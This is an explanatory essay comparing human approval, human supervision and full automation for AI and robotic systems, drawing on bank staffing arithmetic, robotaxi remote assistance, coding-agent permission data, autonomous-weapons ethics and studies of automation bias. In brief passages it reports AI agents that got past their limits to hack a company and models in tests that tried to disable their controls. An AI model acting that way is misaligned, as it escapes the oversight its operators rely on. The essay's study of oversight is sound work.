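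The rule leaves out timing, which matters for both kinds of oversight. Requiring approval keeps good applicants waiting, while a supervisor may catch an error only after it has taken effect. If the bank pays out each loan after an hour but a flagged loan waits two hours for an officer, the money will be gone before the officer spots the mistake.

If half of the supervisors' 67 catches come too late, and a late catch recovers half the loss, the 67 are worth about 50 timely catches. Approval then takes 26 hours of work for each extra error it stops, down from 115. If a late catch recovers nothing, the figure falls to about 14. The bank could hold every flagged loan until somebody looks at it, but those applicants would then wait, as they would under approval.

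### How many machines one person can supervise

A loan decision needs a person's attention at most once, but a robot or vehicle keeps running and may need help repeatedly. Staffing therefore depends on how many machines one person can look after, which engineers call fan-out.

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked out how many machines one person can oversee from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it running properly again.

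*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a robot runs for 20 minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of help, one person can handle 11 robots (20 ÷ 2 + 1). The "+ 1" is the robot receiving help while the other ten keep working. After 22 minutes, each robot has had its turn.

This formula assumes that only one robot needs attention at a time. The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues corrected it to account for waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

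*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With an average wait of three minutes, the operator in the example can handle five robots instead of 11. But waiting time depends on how many robots the operator has, so a designer can't measure it once and put it in the formula. The designer has to simulate the work or try it with real operators.

The average workload is misleading because several robots can need help at once. Eleven robots that each need help for two minutes in every 22 would keep one operator busy all the time if their needs never overlapped. But if they need help at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time, and none will need it about 35% of the time. The operator can't use that idle time to help robots that haven't stopped yet. In practice the overlap is worse, because robots still waiting for help add to those that have just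 stopped.

Operators are overloaded less often when they share robots. If one operator has only five of these robots, two or more will still need help at once about 7% of the time. If ten operators share fifty, more than ten robots will need help at once less than 1% of the time.

But sharing helps only if the machines have problems independently, and often they don't. A storm or a faulty update can affect all of them at once. Suppose the bank's connection to the credit records fails and the software flags 2,000 loans in an hour. At ten minutes each, that is 333 hours of work, or about seven working days for the six officers. Even if the estimate of 240 flags a day were right on every other day of the year, the officers couldn't keep up on this one. A supervisor is most useful when something has gone badly wrong, which is also when the alarms are most likely to arrive together.

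### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies provide the best public data on staffing at scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in mid-February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, including any that were parked or charging.

The fleet was then providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so they could give each ride at most about 1.8 minutes of attention on average.

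Waymo says that its agents answer requests for information from the cars and don't continuously monitor them, so a ratio of 43 cars to each agent doesn't mean that each agent watches 43 cars. The car can use or reject an agent's advice. For most of the driving, the agents are neither gates nor switches in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car drives without them and they can't veto what it does.

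In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how this kind of work is done. Most described something similar, but Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a driverless Aurora truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This makes waiting much less dangerous, but a stopped truck still delivers nothing and a stopped taxi can block a street.

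Companies also have ways to handle a rush of requests. According to Waymo's letter, an interaction typically lasts only seconds, after which the agent returns to a shared pool to help another car. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds people or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Cutting the number of cars is a sensible response to simultaneous alarms because it reduces the workload instead of relying on staff to work faster.

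Calculating fan-out also requires knowing how long a car runs between requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

A ratio of one agent to 43 cars doesn't show how autonomous Waymo's cars are, because it doesn't show how often they get help. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The cars would then get help about every three miles if the agents were always busy, but only about every 28 miles if the agents were busy a tenth of the time.

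The ratio may also be out of date. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo's driverless service by September 2026 and noted that the company does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, nearly the total for all cities in February.

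The letters also give a more realistic figure for working time. May Mobility, another operator of driverless vehicles, counts 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift after breaks. With those hours, the invented bank would need 87 approvers instead of 75, and seven supervisors instead of six. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five people, each working five such shifts a week.

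None of these staffing calculations account for human reviewers giving wrong answers. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### What users of coding agents do

Programmers who work with AI agents can choose between approval and supervision, and many have moved towards supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for approval of each action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

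Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks users change their method as they learn. Beginners can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

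This seems plausible to me as an account of the average user, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than people who gave up after ten.

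The number of steps also matters, as the staffing formula would suggest, because a task with hundreds of steps creates a very long queue for an approver. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

Coding also suits supervision because programmers can usually undo a mistake, so catching one late does much less harm than it does at the bank. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't see what its customers' systems did next. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that move money or treat patients.

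According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. At the invented bank, an approver who caught every error would still approve 99% of decisions. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They evidently read some things, although a person may also reject a sound plan because they now want something else.

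A programmer can approve plans instead of individual commands. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so the programmer has far fewer decisions to review and can spend longer on each. The work as a whole still needs the programmer's approval before it starts, but the programmer is only on the loop for the individual commands. The workload argument is much weaker against approving plans than against approving every command.

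Anthropic went further on August 14, 2026, when it changed the default mode for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In the new default, an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Users at business customers that adopted this mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Some of that increase may be because the keenest teams adopted it first, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

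Cheng and Cheng propose a gradual version of the same move, suggesting that it may be safe to automate actions if people repeatedly approve similar ones. But someone who approves without reading leaves the same record as someone who reads carefully and agrees. Before automating, an organisation should insert a few known errors and see whether the approvers notice.

### What practitioners expect

Outside coding, approval is still the norm. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, from industries including telecoms, banking, defence and energy. Nearly all said a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, not to form a representative sample, and expectations are weaker evidence than what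 Claude Code's users have done.

Workload is part of the reason. In the companies that provide software services, people do the checking, and the amount to check is growing faster than their capacity. But a development lead in airline crew planning described what he called the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most of the AI's outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong. As with the bank that has the poor alarm, supervision would save that company just as much time but let many more errors through.

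An engineering consultant who works on underwater robots wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He had seen engineers give a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, the vehicle went off course and triggered its own kill switch.

Some organisations have ruled out moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight for now, however much work it would save. An engineering lead at a retail bank told Bosch and colleagues that the bank's policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, which prevents the move even where the technology would allow it. He expected that law to change quickly in a war.

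## The cases for approving every decision and for removing the person

The workload argument judges approval by how much work it takes to catch each error. Many people who want a person to approve every decision have other reasons, such as what an organisation owes to the people it makes decisions about. Others would remove the person, because they think people are too slow or make the decisions worse. Much of the debate concerns weapons, where mistakes kill people and there is often little time to prevent them.

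### The case for approval

Approval can stop a harmful decision before it takes effect, while supervision often finds it afterwards. A bank officer who later notices that a loan was wrongly refused can apologise and offer the money, but nobody can undo a drone strike that has killed a family.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack. They had time to check because no counterattack would start without a human order. If they had only been able to veto a counterattack, they would have had to find the fault before the time for a veto ran out.

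The argument from irreversible harm has four premises:

1. Some decisions, if wrong, do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. People can prevent such harm only by stopping the decision before it takes effect.
3. Only approval guarantees that the decision waits for a person. Under supervision it goes ahead if the person is busy or asleep.
4. Anyone who exposes others to such harm owes them that guarantee.

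*Conclusion: a person should approve every decision that could do serious harm nobody can undo.*

This conclusion doesn't require a person to approve every decision, even though every decision is irreversible in some way. The bank can't give a credit card applicant back a week of waiting, for example, but a lost week is rarely a serious harm, so an officer wouldn't need to approve every card.

The third premise guarantees only that the decision waits for a click, which a person can give without thinking. The argument also assumes that waiting is safe. If a rocket is falling on a town, an air defence crew that waits for approval risks the kind of harm that approval is meant to prevent. So the argument supports requiring approval for irreversible acts where wrongly holding back is safer than wrongly acting, such as a drone strike or the deletion of records that have no backup.

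Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that they violate human dignity. In a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the report says this concern would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that in each case "a human being should decide afresh" whether to use force. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller quotes and disagrees with him in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

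This argument could reach far beyond weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and using the data for decisions that harm them. Refusing someone a bank loan because of a score seems to fit the definition. But the campaign grants that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, so it isn't asking for a person to approve them all.

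Where the dignity argument does apply, an approval step alone does not satisfy it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) describes military staff who sign off as many as 80 suggested targets in an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" At that rate, they have 45 seconds for each target. They are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but they can hardly be making a fresh decision each time, which is what Heyns wanted.

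Approval also shows that someone with authority has consented. A loan officer who signs a loan has agreed to it on the bank's behalf, whereas one who lets a veto period expire may have agreed or may not have seen the application.

The applicant also knows from the signature whom to ask for an explanation. In Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, the neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan discusses software that summarises the evaluations of trainee doctors. He wouldn't let a tool alone determine who passes, partly because it may be biased. The article adds that a trainee can challenge a biased examiner and ask for reasons, whereas a score feels like a rule that somebody has merely applied. It concedes that approval is slower, but sees the delay as a benefit because it forces people to stay engaged.

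Naming someone as responsible for a decision is only useful if that person really made it. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that doctors kept in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures of a system they couldn't understand. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes the opposite problem for commanders, in which confidence scores and validation procedures can work as a "moral car wash", so that leaders see violence as technically authorised and not as their own act. It implies that institutions should make leaders take responsibility for the decision, which requires more than their signature.

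Two papers against full autonomy make narrower recommendations than their titles might suggest. Mitchell and colleagues compare the benefits and risks of AI agents for 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and find that risks grow as people give up control. They sort agents into five levels of autonomy, from programs whose next step doesn't depend on the model's output to agents that write and run their own code beyond the limits people set. They oppose only the highest level and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

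Coding agents now write and run code all day, so whether one is fully autonomous under this definition depends on whether its limits hold. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 got past theirs. Four Hugging Face employees wrote the paper.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) give 12 arguments in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. Their main worry is an AI system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and they cite tests in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. They also want to keep human oversight even where full automation would be possible and profitable, so that workers have time to learn new skills. Unlike the workload argument, this counts the officers' jobs as a benefit.

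Still, they let developers choose the form of oversight for each use, so a bank could follow their advice by using supervisors. Their warning that many people accept AI's answers uncritically even counts against relying on approval, because such people would make poor approvers.

### The case for removing the person

Some decisions leave no time for anyone to approve or veto them. If a driver takes a second and a half to respond to an alert, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres before the brakes go on. A car that waited for confirmation would sometimes hit the obstacle first, yet Kandikatla and Radeljić include collision avoidance among the manoeuvres that need human confirmation or strict human authority.

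Weapons raise the same problem. Heller expects combat between machines to become so fast that people can't monitor it effectively, let alone control it. He thinks nobody could control a swarm of small weapons that share information and coordinate their own strikes.

Supervision also requires a working connection, as T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. In Ukraine both sides use electronic warfare against drones that depend on a radio link to a pilot. A drone that has lost its link cannot request approval or receive a veto, so it must abandon the attack or finish it alone. Hammes argues that it would be deeply unethical for a country to go to war without giving its citizens the weapons to win.

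People also make errors. Heller thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes angry, and have little time to think. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after operators ignored information from the ship's Aegis combat system that the plane was climbing, not descending.

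Heller argues that a person supervising a weapon in combat suffers from many of the same problems. People who program and launch the weapon decide beforehand, when they can deliberate, so he expects them to make fewer mistakes. But they know less about the particular attack, because they can't see who will be standing beside the target when the weapon arrives.

An overseer in name only can also give false comfort. A bank might test its software less because an officer will check the results, while the officer might check less because the bank has tested the software. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warn that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security or increase errors. They also doubt that it cures bias, since it may only replace the machine's bias with a person's. Schwarz and Renic, who reject Heller's case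 for autonomous weapons, agree with him that a human on the loop is "no panacea".

The philosopher Erich Riesen makes a different kind of argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). Others have defended drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and moral guilt. If autonomous weapons follow the laws of war as reliably as weapons with a human in the loop, using them means fewer young soldiers have to live with having killed someone.

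The blame for a mistake would then spread among designers, testers, commanders and regulators. Riesen thinks this is better than putting it all on one person, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100. He also argues that a robot can take risks a soldier can't. It could hold its fire until it was more certain of its target, or use a non-lethal weapon at close range. This might also benefit enemy soldiers and civilians.

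Riesen presents these as strong reasons that other considerations could outweigh, and he recommends continuing research and not banning the weapons now. His longer paper, *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defends both supervised and fully autonomous weapons, so it is a better argument against requiring a person to approve every decision than against having a person supervise the system.

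Critics have attacked several steps of Riesen's argument. Adewumi and colleagues complain that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws of war the weapons should follow or how anyone would verify that they follow them reliably. The US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander, in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), doubts that soldiers would escape the guilt. He argues that a commander can't control every trained Marine in the field but still feels responsible for what they do, and that the operator of an autonomous weapon might feel the same. His argument is theoretical and doesn't include measurements of how operators feel.

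Spreading responsibility doesn't require removing the person. Riesen imagines a panel of 11 ethicists, civilians and commanders who vote on whether to allow a drone strike. The strike can't happen unless they vote for it, so they share responsibility for a decision that people still make. He also says that diffuse responsibility won't make an autonomous weapon careless, as it might a drone pilot. But it could make the people who test and launch the weapon careless.

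Schwarz and Renic question the evidence that machines will outperform soldiers. One accuracy figure Heller cites, nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. They also argue that programming a weapon differs from deciding to kill at the moment of the attack, because the programmer can't know exactly what the weapon will do.

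Heller answers them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He agrees that people should distrust companies' claims. His test is whether a weapon would follow the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers in a particular kind of combat. He thinks weapons could meet this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. He asks what moral reason there would be to use soldiers if a machine killed fewer civilians.

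A believer in the dignity argument can answer that how people are killed matters as well as how many. That seems hard to justify to the additional victims. But Heller's question is a strong objection only once somebody has shown that the machine kills fewer civilians, and nobody has shown this for most kinds of combat.

### Approving only above a threshold of harm

People who prefer supervision can accept much of the case for approval by requiring approval only for decisions that could do enough harm to justify it. Dinstein and Kim give the example of a customer service chatbot. A person should probably approve a reimbursement, but having someone check every answer about where to find a form would cancel the chatbot's benefit.

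Kandikatla and Radeljić, who want people to treat AI outputs as tools, propose a more systematic threshold. An organisation rates how strongly the system influences a decision and how bad an error would be. The second rating depends on how severe and probable the harm is, and whether anybody would detect the error in time.

For example, software that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequences, so a counsellor reviews its predictions before acting. Software that schedules medical appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so staff only supervise it.

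The case for approval depends mostly on whether a decision can be reversed, which this scheme doesn't rate separately. A $10,000 payment needs approval first if a mistake would lose the money at once, but not if the bank can recall the payment for a week. The bank should therefore base its approval threshold on the loss it couldn't recover, and set the threshold lower where it would be slow to notice an error.

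A threshold for single decisions can also miss harm that accumulates. If the software wrongly refuses thousands of small credit cards to self-employed people, no single refusal is serious enough to need approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's actions may each seem safe but combine in harmful ways. For instance, an agent could split one large payment into 50 small ones. Limits on daily totals would help with the payments, and audits with the refusals. Approving each action separately might help with neither, because each action could look fine on its own.

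A threshold fully answers the argument from irreversible harm, which itself concludes that there should be a threshold. It only partly answers the dignity argument, because someone who thinks a person should judge other people won't be satisfied to hear that the harm was small. But campaigners who accept some automated decisions also need a threshold, presumably based on how much the decision matters to the person affected.

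People can consent to a rule and take responsibility for it without approving each decision made under it. The bank's directors can authorise all loans of a certain kind, and a named manager can answer for the policy. An applicant would then know who chose the rule, but nobody would have considered their case. That may be acceptable for a refused credit card if the applicant can appeal to a person, but it probably isn't for someone facing prison.

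### Limits instead of a person

The reply to the case for removing the person is that people remain in control when they set limits in advance. For example, drivers don't approve each use of automatic emergency braking, but people can change its settings if cars brake too often.

Advocates of removal say much the same about weapons. Hammes describes even a land mine as a weapon in which a "human starts the loop", because people chose its trigger and location. Heller calls autonomous weapons highly sophisticated tools for carrying out human intentions. He borrows an idea from the engineer Mary Cummings and wants "meaningful human certification" before an attack to replace human control during it. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon could do the job at least as well as soldiers.

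Both camps see the machine as a tool, but they disagree about what people should be able to do once it is running. Riesen gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which in one setting searches a fixed area for enemy radar and attacks without supervision. Its limits are narrow, and it doesn't target people. But after launch nobody can correct a mistake about the area, and certifying the weapon didn't change that. A supporter of supervision would want a way to call it back wherever a radio link could survive.

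Limits work best for narrow tasks that a system repeats many times, such as emergency braking. Engineers can learn from thousands of cases in which the braking worked or failed. They have fewer chances to learn from a weapon used in a new war, and its failures may kill people.

Limits also can't cover what nobody knows how to specify. Heller accepts that only a person could judge some situations, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, makes a similar distinction in *Robots and Respect* (2016), conceding that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit.

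### Who has to justify an exception

Hardly anyone in this debate wants the same arrangement everywhere. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose conditions for meaningful human control Heller quotes, wants people to have enough time to deliberate about a target, but also a way to abort an attack quickly, which is a form of supervision rather than prior approval. Hammes thinks refusing autonomous weapons was right during the long US drone campaigns, when analysts had days or weeks to prepare each strike, and would still be right under those conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer supervision but keep a small role for approval.

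The positions differ in what happens by default and in who has to justify departing from it.

| Position | Default | Exceptions its defenders can accept | Who must justify an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Minor or reversible decisions | Whoever wants to automate |
| Supervision | The system acts and a person can stop it | Approval above a threshold of harm; limits alone where people are too slow | Whoever wants to add a gate or take away the switch |
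| Removal | The system acts alone within its limits | Human decisions where there is time and people do better | Whoever wants to put a person back |

Not all advocates of autonomous weapons accept the burden of proof in the table's last row. Heller always puts it on the state that wants to use the weapon, so soldiers keep the job when nobody knows whether a machine would do better. Riesen puts it on people who want a ban, and describes his own arguments as a "normative hill" they must overcome.

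A treaty could settle the matter for weapons, but governments haven't agreed to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* records support for a treaty midway through a UN review conference in November 2026. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate because the US and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

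The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the bank starts lending to small businesses and doesn't yet know how often its software gets these loans wrong. If approval is the default, officers read every application until the bank can show that the software is good enough. If supervision is the default, the software lends from the first day, and anyone who wants officers to approve the loans has to show that the losses could be large. If removal is the default, the bank sets a lending limit and leaves the software to run, and a manager who wants even one supervisor has to argue for one without a record of mistakes.

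## What approval catches and what it misses

The bank example assumed, for illustration, that approvers catch 60% of the software's errors. If real approvers catch far fewer, or overturn too many good decisions, the bank could employ 75 of them and lend no better than the software would alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar when they warn that approvers become rubber stamps. Researchers have tested reviewers in medicine, hiring and programming, and the results are mixed.

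### People with AI against AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and so acted as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

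On average, the combinations of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the spread between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The combinations did worse by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people mostly chose from fixed options, and better by 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

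Critics of oversight often cite this result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes loose talk of humans in the loop, is one example. But the result compares the combination with the better of the two alone, which is a demanding benchmark. A bank that already owns lending software wants to know whether adding an officer improves on the software alone. Compared with AI alone, the combinations did 0.30 better overall and 0.22 better in decision tasks, though the true average could be zero in both cases. In tasks with a yes-or-no answer, which are the closest to approving a loan, they did an estimated 0.17 worse, which could also be chance.

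These averages combine two different situations. Adding a person made the results 0.53 worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than people, but 2.20 better when people were better than the AI, which is a very large gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows both effects, using the same design and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, so adding people raised the number of errors per 100 reviews from 27 to 31. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding people to the AI cut the errors per 100 photographs from 27 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

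If that is right, approval protects best where the approver could do the job better than the software, and may do harm otherwise. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so it probably now matches or beats approvers at many tasks they used to do better.

The meta-analysis is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which counts every error the same. Suppose a loan officer reviewing an AI's approvals wrongly refuses ten sound loans of $1,000 each and stops two fraudulent ones of $500,000 each. The bank makes eight more errors than it would have without the officer, but saves almost a million dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason in areas such as radiology and bail, even where the AI is more accurate on average. This doesn't show that approvers are good at catching rare, serious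 errors.

### How a wrong answer reaches the reviewer

Automation bias arises largely because people who have accepted a computer's solution tend to stop looking for evidence against it, or to disregard that evidence. Time pressure makes this worse. A loan officer who sees "approve" on the screen may skim the file for reasons to agree and never reach the page that shows a tax return is missing. Reviewers also defer to the computer because they feel unqualified to question a complicated calculation.

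Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. If the software estimates an applicant's risk of default at 4%, an officer who would otherwise have said 12% might read the whole file and settle on 6%. The officer considered the evidence, and may even distrust the software, but adjusted too little from its estimate. So telling officers to read every page could reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

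*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment published in the journal Radiology (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. An AI system suggested a category for each mammogram on a standard scale for reporting breast scans. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

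In another experiment, from 2021, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they were given a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. A plausible explanation gives the reviewer a reason to agree, whether or not the recommendation is right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

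Neither experiment shows that reviewers do worse with AI overall, since wrong advice may be rare and correct advice helps. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly alone, 95% when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, and the AI is right 90% of the time. The radiologist is then correct on 89.5% of scans with the AI's help, compared with 80% for the radiologist alone and 90% for the AI alone. For every 100 scans, the radiologist corrects four of the AI's ten errors but misreads four or five scans that the AI read correctly.

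### Recruiters who improved on the machine

Approval is often meant to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. According to the EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these would let a biased system's decisions through and might overrule a fair one.

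*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found more encouraging results in real recruiting. The study analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a CV database. Recruiters could examine the list before running their own searches, or skip it.

Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a score of 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the score would have been 0.699. The score was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.854 for those who used it and then searched for themselves.

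Human review clearly helped here, but only one part of it, picking candidates from the software's list, resembles approval. Among the vacancies where recruiters used the list, its top candidates scored 0.710 and the recruiters' picks from it scored 0.791. Those picks were better than the software's but no better than the choices of recruiters working without it. The candidates recruiters found afterwards in their own searches scored highest, at 0.876. A loan officer who can only accept or reject a recommendation can't search for alternatives in this way.

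Recruiters also chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. The study did not include deliberately bad recommendations to test whether recruiters would notice them. Parity measures fairness between groups, so a balanced selection could still contain unsuitable people. Kaya works for Jobindex, which built the software.

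Other research on recruiters suggests that the quality of the AI affects how hard people try. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this holds elsewhere, a bank's officers may become less careful when the bank buys better software.

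### Review on paper

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases. The high rate may mean that officers trust a good tool, or that they have stopped judging for themselves.

As with the permission requests in Claude Code, agreement alone doesn't show whether human review catches errors. An auditor would have to find out whether officers changed the ratings that were wrong. That is hard because when police protect a woman and no attack follows, nobody knows whether she was ever in danger.

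The evidence is clearer for Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. Even an adviser with no automation bias might therefore have let a wrong category stand.

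In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green argues that requiring this sort of review can be worse than useless. As Wilson and colleagues present the argument, such policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. In Green's words, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

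Approval could make things worse even if the approvers are fairly good. Without approvers, the bank's software makes 120 errors a day. Suppose the directors, reassured that officers will check everything, buy cheaper software that makes 360. Officers who catch 60% of those leave 144, which is 24 more than the better software would have made with nobody checking.

The EDPS shares this worry, and wants systems that violate fundamental rights banned outright, with no reliance on a reviewer to repair them.

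The damage from the loophole depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. If it would have bought the same software and let it run unchecked, even a weak approver may catch some errors. If the promise of human review made the purchase acceptable, Green's objection is serious. Wilson and colleagues also report Green's claim that no empirical evidence shows oversight improving decisions. That claim now looks too strong, given the later studies of bird photographs and Danish recruiters.

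### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many approval requests. Users of coding agents are especially prone to it because one session can produce hundreds of requests.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a large test of whether human approval catches dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

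Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not the low starting rate. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. People guarding their own files might do better. The testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting the automated check that replaced approval as the default.

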